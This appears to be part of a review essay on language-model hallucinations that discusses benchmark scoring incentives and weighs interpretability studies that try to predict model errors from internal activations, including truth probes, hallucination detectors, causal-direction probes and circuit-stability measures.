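Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucinations to how benchmarks score answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can never lower a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is 9 points. A model with 60% confidence would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points by answering,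 so it should say "I don't know", which still scores 0.

The argument about scoring is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under both scoring rules to see how much its hallucinations changed.

### Which explanation fits which error

| Error | Explanation that fits best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three different birthdays for one person | A missing fact and a habit of guessing | Names don't predict dates, and the answer kept changing |
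| A common answer in place of a rarer one in the synthetic data | A misapplied pattern | Training included the right answer, and errors rose with the ratio of common to rare statements |
| "Japanese" after a sentence about Honda | A misapplied pattern | The added sentence determined the wrong answer |
| A statement that contradicts a supplied article | Evidence with too little weight | Strengthening the evidence often restored the fact, but the source of the wrong token is unknown |
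| A widespread misconception | False training text | The pattern was never accurate |
| A wrong count of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | A limitation of the model | DeepSeek's reasoning model spells the word out and counts correctly |

Kalai and colleagues discuss the last two kinds of error themselves. They also list a separate cause, questions that are unlike the training data, so they don't claim that rare facts explain every hallucination.

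Several explanations can apply to one error. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-4o the link to a research paper and asked for a summary, without letting it search the web. It instead described the paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. GPT-4o kept naming Adam when parts of a similar link appeared among random words, so the link seems to have been the trigger. But the model probably couldn't have known which paper the link led to. That missing fact would explain why it had no correct answer, and training that rewards guessing would explain why it answered anyway. The association between the link and Adam would explain why it chose that paper. Claude's error about Karpathy is similar, since recognising his name suppressed a refusal but didn't supply the title of a paper.

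The explanations make different predictions when the model has learned the right fact. If a researcher added training statements about a common fact while keeping the number about a similar, rare fact constant, overshadowing predicts more errors about the rare fact. The argument from missing facts gives no reason to expect more, because the model has seen the rare fact as often as before. Asking the question in several wordings would also help distinguish the explanations. If a model reliably gives the right answer to one wording and the same wrong answer to another, it has learned the fact, and something in the second wording is interfering. This happened with the sentence templates that led OLMo-2 to answer "province" instead of "Spain".

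### Deciding in advance what counts as the wrong context

Almost any false statement resembles something in a large body of training text, so a researcher who starts from the error can nearly always find a pattern that might have produced it. The researcher can then say the pattern did not hold in that context simply because the answer was wrong. Sun and colleagues start from the false output too, but they then test the trigger they find in new text, and it could fail that test. Their framework also covers errors where no fragment is strongly associated with either the true or the false answer, which is how it explains errors about rare facts. If weak associations count as well as strong ones, hardly any error could contradict the framework.

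Some examples of overshadowing have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that when a short question described a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave it no chance of being alive, but when the question described the whole experiment, it gave the cat a 50% chance. The familiar version of the puzzle starts with a live cat, so it is easy to say afterwards which pattern the model applied. A single example also can't show how often long descriptions cause such errors.

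Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the competing answers and their frequencies in synthetic data before training. *Stochastic Chameleons* partly avoids it by using randomly chosen unrelated sentences, but people decided whether an answer reflected a sentence after seeing both. The researchers could have written down the expected wrong answer for each pair beforehand.

Such a test should also count the cases where the same pattern gives a correct answer. Cheng and colleagues found that an unrelated sentence sometimes led a model to the right language through the same faulty process. If *A Secret* had been a Japanese film, the answer "Japanese" would have been counted as correct, and an analysis of errors alone would have missed the case.

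## Can looking inside a model predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs?

Tests of a model's answers can't cover every wording that users will try, so researchers would like to predict errors from the model's internal activity before they happen. A reliable warning of this kind would be useful even to people who don't care how the model works. Several studies from 2025 looked for one, with very different results.

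Most of them report a score called AUC. Suppose a probe scores statements by how likely they are to be true. Then

AUC = P(a random true statement scores higher than a random false one)

with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Truth probes on altered statements

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a model might fail on a reworded question. The model may represent the fact in a stable way but not apply it to the new wording (brittle performance), or the representation itself may depend on the wording (brittle knowledge).

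To tell these apart, they took true and false statements from four datasets. The simplest, True-False, covers subjects such as cities and animals. The others pair questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA with right or wrong answers. The researchers altered the statements in five ways:

- typos, with one to five random character edits
- stray punctuation, from every 25 characters to every 5
- "Yoda speak", which moves the end of a sentence to the front
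- machine translation into French or Spanish
- negation, which reverses whether the statement is true.

The study covered ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, a linear probe and a small neural network, each take as input the model's vector at the statement's last token. A third method, P(True), prompts the model to say whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of its two possible answers.

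In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements. As typos, punctuation and unusual word order made the statements less predictable to the model, AUC fell. The researchers measured predictability by perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p_i)

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10.

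Perplexity is an imperfect stand-in here for distance from the training data. For an OLMo model, whose training text is public, perplexity correlated at −0.69 with how often the statements' word sequences occurred in that text. Translation barely raised perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B, but it lowered AUC more than the other changes.

Haller and colleagues measure each decline by the slope of a line fitted to AUC against perplexity. For the neural-network probe on True-False, the slope was −0.43 in Llama 3.1 8B, −1.53 in Llama 3.1 70B and −0.07 in Gemma 3 4B. Haller and colleagues suggest that larger models may have less robust representations.

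The slopes are a poor basis for that comparison. The paper calls them standardized, but a standardized slope with one predictor is a correlation, which can't go below −1, and one reported value is −5.30. If the slopes are instead per unit of perplexity, they depend on how predictable the text was to begin with. Doubling a perplexity of 6 adds 6 units and doubling a perplexity of 19 adds 19, so the same fall in AUC would look about three times as steep in the first case.

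This could partly explain a surprising result about MMLU topics. US history questions had a perplexity of 6.3 and a slope of −1.80, while electrical engineering questions had a perplexity of 19.3 and a slope of −0.20. Electrical engineering also started with an AUC of only 0.64, so it had less room to fall. Larger models usually assign text lower perplexity, which could make the 70B model look brittle for the same reason. But with P(True), the 70B model's slope on True-False was gentler than the 8B model's. The decline itself is well supported for the Llama and OLMo models, but the Gemma models' slopes were close to zero on several datasets.

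### Does the knowledge break, or only the probe?

A probe can stop working even though the information is still in the model, so Haller and colleagues train a new probe on each altered set of statements. Earlier work had found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. When Haller and colleagues retrained probes on negated statements, these separated true from false as well as probes did on the original statements. The model therefore still represented the truth of negated statements, and the earlier failure came from the probes.

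Retraining doesn't rule out the same explanation for the other changes. The researchers chose the best layer for each probe using the original statements, then kept that layer for the altered ones. A model may need more layers to process a misspelt or translated sentence. The probes also read only the last token, which can be a different word after reordering. Because random typos differ from one statement to the next, a probe may need more examples to find the same signal.

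Some edits may also make a statement false or unreadable, since changing one digit can make a true date wrong and five edits can make an obscure name unrecognisable. Asking people to judge the altered statements would show how much of the decline this explains.

P(True), which doesn't use a trained probe, also declined. But it measures an answer from the model, so its decline is evidence of brittle performance and can't establish that the underlying knowledge is brittle.

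On MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the slope for the neural-network probe was −0.67, compared with −0.53 on the full set. A correct answer to the original wording therefore doesn't guarantee a stable internal signal. A more informative test would check whether the probe fails on altered questions that the model still answers correctly. If it often did, the probe would be at fault.

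### Hallucination detectors on new datasets

Someone who wants to catch a deployed model's errors can't train a new probe for every kind of input. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested whether existing detectors work on new kinds of input. They began with ReDeEP, a leading method that combines measurements of how much the model attends to the supplied text and how much its MLP layers change its predictions.

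On RAGTruth, the collection of checked answers that Chen and colleagues also used, ReDeEP had an overall AUC of 0.73 with Llama-2-7B. But RAGTruth combines three tasks, and the AUC was lower on each one separately, at 0.64 for answering questions, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for turning structured data into prose.

The overall score is higher because hallucinations are much more common in the data-to-prose task. Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that labels every answer from that task a hallucination and every other answer sound. It never looks at the answer, yet its AUC was 0.71. The paper's results imply a test set with 150 answers per task, of which 123 data-to-prose answers, 52 question answers and 51 summaries contained hallucinations. For a yes-or-no rule, AUC is the average of the share of hallucinations it flags and the share of sound answers it passes:

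(123/226 + 197/224) / 2 = 0.71

A detector that reads activations could easily learn the same shortcut. The data-to-prose prompts contain JSON, a structured data format, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer could identify those prompts perfectly.

The researchers then took detectors fitted to RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The AUCs with Llama-2-7B were:

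| Detector | RAGTruth | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest (many small decision trees) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Classifier on sparse autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

ReDeEP's settings still have to be chosen, even though it doesn't train a probe. On a third dataset, Dolly, its AUC with Llama-3-8B was 0.62 when the settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

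Activations may still contain information about hallucinations. Within single RAGTruth tasks, where the JSON shortcut doesn't help, linear probes still reached 0.64 to 0.69. Different kinds of hallucination may affect activations differently. A summary that contradicts its article has little in common with an invented biography, so a detector for one wouldn't necessarily catch the other. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore recommend building detectors for narrower problems, such as whether a model knows the person in the question. They also recommend comparing every detector with a simple rule like theirs and testing it on a dataset that wasn't used to tune it.

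### Signals that help to cause the answer

A signal such as the presence of JSON correlates with errors in one dataset without causing them. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) expected that signals the model uses to compute its answer would be more reliable. They tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by predicting whether each of the model's answers was correct.

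The approach starts from an intermediate value that the task requires. In IOI, for example, the model has to determine whether the answer is the first or the second name. In PriceTag, where the task is to judge whether an item's cost lies between two limits, the model has to compare the cost with each limit.

A method called distributed alignment search then looks for the few directions in the residual stream that carry this value. It copies only those directions from one run into another:

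r_new = r_base − QᵀQ r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r_base and r_source are vectors from two different prompts, and the rows of Q are the directions. The search adjusts Q until the swap has the expected effect. If the answer to the source prompt is the first name in it, the model should now answer the base prompt with the first name in that prompt.

Huang and colleagues use these directions to predict errors in two ways:

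- *Counterfactual simulation* copies the value from a new question into several familiar questions that the model answered correctly. If the value is "first name", each familiar question should now produce its own first name. The more often the swaps have the expected effect, the more likely the method considers the new answer to be correct.
- *Value probing* trains a classifier on familiar prompts to tell whether the value is "first" or "second". When the classifier is unsure about a new prompt, the method predicts a wrong answer. It needs no examples of wrong answers and doesn't have to rerun the model.

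A weakness of counterfactual simulation is that the researcher needs an expected value to know what the swaps should produce. If that value comes from the model's own answer, a model that has cleanly computed the wrong value will pass the test. If it comes from the prompt, the researcher has in effect already solved the problem. The paper allows either source for IOI, so its near-perfect scores on that task are less impressive if the researchers used the prompt.

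They compared both methods with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, and with ordinary probes for correctness. They fitted everything on familiar prompts, then changed details that shouldn't affect the answer. Some of the AUCs on the changed prompts were as follows, with the best of several versions for confidence and simulation:

| Task and change | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe at last token | Counterfactual simulation |
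|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| IOI, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| RAVEL (factual recall), different solved examples | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP (following an instruction), reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
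| UnlearnHP, longer prompt | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC in eight of ten such tests and, according to the paper, improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. Value probing was less consistent, with AUCs from 0.61 to 0.87.

Simulation differs from a probe in more than the signal it uses, since it also reruns the model many times. A fairer test of causal signals is to train the same kind of probe in different places. Averaged over the tasks, the AUCs were:

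| What the probe reads | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that carry the intermediate value | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Background directions without that value | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The causal directions barely beat the last token on familiar prompts but had a clearer lead on changed ones, as the researchers expected. That lead was still modest, and it didn't hold in every case. When they reworded the IOI templates, the probe on background directions scored higher (0.75) than the one on causal directions (0.67).

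Vectors with a causal role don't always predict errors well, either. Some in early layers strongly affected the answer when swapped but were poor predictors. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The test sets were half right answers and half wrong ones, which may make the methods look more practical than they are. On the longer UnlearnHP prompts, only about 4% of answers were wrong. At that rate, a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones would flag 32 of the 40 wrong answers in every 1,000, along with 192 of the 960 right ones. Only one in seven flagged answers would be wrong.

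The approach also requires someone to know the steps of the task. MMLU questions range from law to algebra, so the researchers could use only the multiple-choice format, and simulation's advantage there was small. Simulation also needs the model's answer to a new question before it can check whether that answer is correct, so it can detect errors but can't predict them in advance.

### Attention patterns and the choice of rule

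Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did try to forecast. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. Two rules fit the training data:

- *Counting:* accept if o(n) = c(n).
- *Nesting:* accept if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j.

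Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. A string like "))((" satisfies only one, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but closes two that were never opened. The researchers kept 1,000 strings of this kind for testing.

All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings but differed widely from one another on the new ones. Some accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected most of them. Another 18 models, all with a single layer, accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on that rule for familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the strings they had to reject, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

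To predict which rule a model would follow, Li and colleagues examined its attention heads on familiar strings. They looked for heads that, at the end of a string, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. A head could attend mainly to either group, but had to do so on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. Of the models that behaved this way, 68% had such a head. The 96% should be compared with a baseline, because nesting was common anyway, and only 2% of the two-layer models clearly leaned towards counting. But the link held separately for two-layer and three-layer models, and the attention patterns improved predictions that already used the models' training settings. The researchers'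 predictors also worked on models that had been held out from fitting.

They found a similar link in 79 models that turned English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, because both are "does". In "The dogs that do wait can move", the first auxiliary is "do" but the main one is "can", and the grammatical rule is to move the main one. Of the models with an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% mostly followed the grammatical rule on new ones. Of the models that followed this rule, 85% had such a head.

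The researchers forced all the heads in the bracket models to attend equally to every earlier position. This made models worse at rejecting badly nested strings if they had heads that consistently attended to the violations. But many models had heads that switched between the two groups of positions, depending on whether the string ended in a violation, and these models surprisingly got better at the task. The presence of switching heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though their attention patterns made it follow the rule less well. These heads may be a by-product of learning the rule, or they may malfunction on new strings. In the question task, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

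The same intervention had large effects on new strings but lowered accuracy on familiar ones by only 0.6% on average. The two effects were only weakly correlated across models (0.24). A component can therefore seem unnecessary when ablated on ordinary inputs even though the model depends on it on other inputs, perhaps because a backup does the same job only on familiar data.

### Circuit stability

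Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a measure that doesn't require a population of models. It is based on the idea that a model with a general method should use the same circuit throughout a task. A model that needs a new circuit for every input length will eventually run out of capacity.

For each connection e in the model M, the measure uses the average increase in error when the researcher ablates that connection:

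c(e) = E[L(M without e) − L(M)]

where L is the error on one example. This gives every connection a score instead of placing it inside or outside the circuit. The researcher divides the task into subtasks, calculates the scores for each, and compares two subtasks by the rank correlation between their scores. Stability is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks, with common subtasks counting for more. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

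In one case study, Gemma-2-2B added pairs of numbers in all 64 combinations of lengths from one to eight digits. Linking combinations with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups. Sums with a longer first number, for example, fell into a different group from sums with a longer second number. Gemma was usually more accurate when the first number was longer, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas a model that applied the rule a + b = b + a could treat both cases alike.

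The link between circuits and accuracy is suggestive, but the correlation gives equal weight to all of the model's roughly 79,000 connections. Most of them probably have little effect, so their order may be largely noise. As with transfer between prompt variants, repeating the search on the same subtask would show how much variation to expect.

A second case study used phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" shouldn't change its value, yet the model used measurably different circuits and its accuracy fell by 40%. For expressions that also contained "and", the circuits again differed but accuracy was steadier. Sun sees this as appropriate, because brackets can change what such an expression means. (The paper's example, "not False and True", is true with or without its brackets. A better one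 is "not False and False", which is false, while "not (False and False)" is true.)

Different circuits therefore count as a fault in one case and a strength in the other. This makes sense to someone who knows the rules of logic, but it means the stability score alone doesn't predict whether a model will generalise.

In the last case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sport were plausible, and both accuracy and stability rose when the models wrote out their reasoning first. The subtasks were random fifths of the dataset, so Sun acknowledges that the experiment in some sense measures how much the scores vary from sample to sample. Longer answers may reduce that variation by averaging over more tokens, whether or not they improve the model's reasoning.

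### Causes, distance and timing

In the bracket models, a head that works against a rule can still predict it, so a signal can be predictive without causing the behaviour. Li and colleagues could measure how reliably a head accompanies a rule, without knowing why it does, because they had 180 models trained on the same task. The developer of a large commercial model has only a few versions to compare, and a signal that tracks errors on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones, as with the JSON cue. If the developer knows that the model uses the signal to produce its answer, they have a reason to expect the signal to last, though the IOI rewording shows that it may not.

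The size of the input shift also matters. In the study by Huang and colleagues, last-token probes averaged 0.71 when names, symbols or phrasing changed but the steps of each task stayed the same. Similar probes fell to about 0.5 between RAGTruth and SQuAD, where the texts, questions and kinds of error all changed. The studies used different models and definitions of an error, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the size of the shift. Still, a detector's score on reworded versions of one task is weak evidence that it will work on another task.

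A prediction is most convincing when it is made before the behaviour is observed. The divergence measures from Han and colleagues require running the model on the reworded question, and they only weakly distinguish flips from stable answers. Sun argues from Gemma's circuit groups that its accuracy should depend on which number is longer, then reports that it does. But Sun found the circuits and measured the accuracy on sums of the same lengths. A harder test would be to measure the stability of many models on sums of up to four digits, then record which ones should fail at eight digits before testing them.

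Gurnee and colleagues came closest to predicting a commercial model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from its internals. They used their account of Claude's line counting to find strings, such as "@@", that would disrupt it. They predicted a particular error on a particular input, so the prediction could easily have been wrong.
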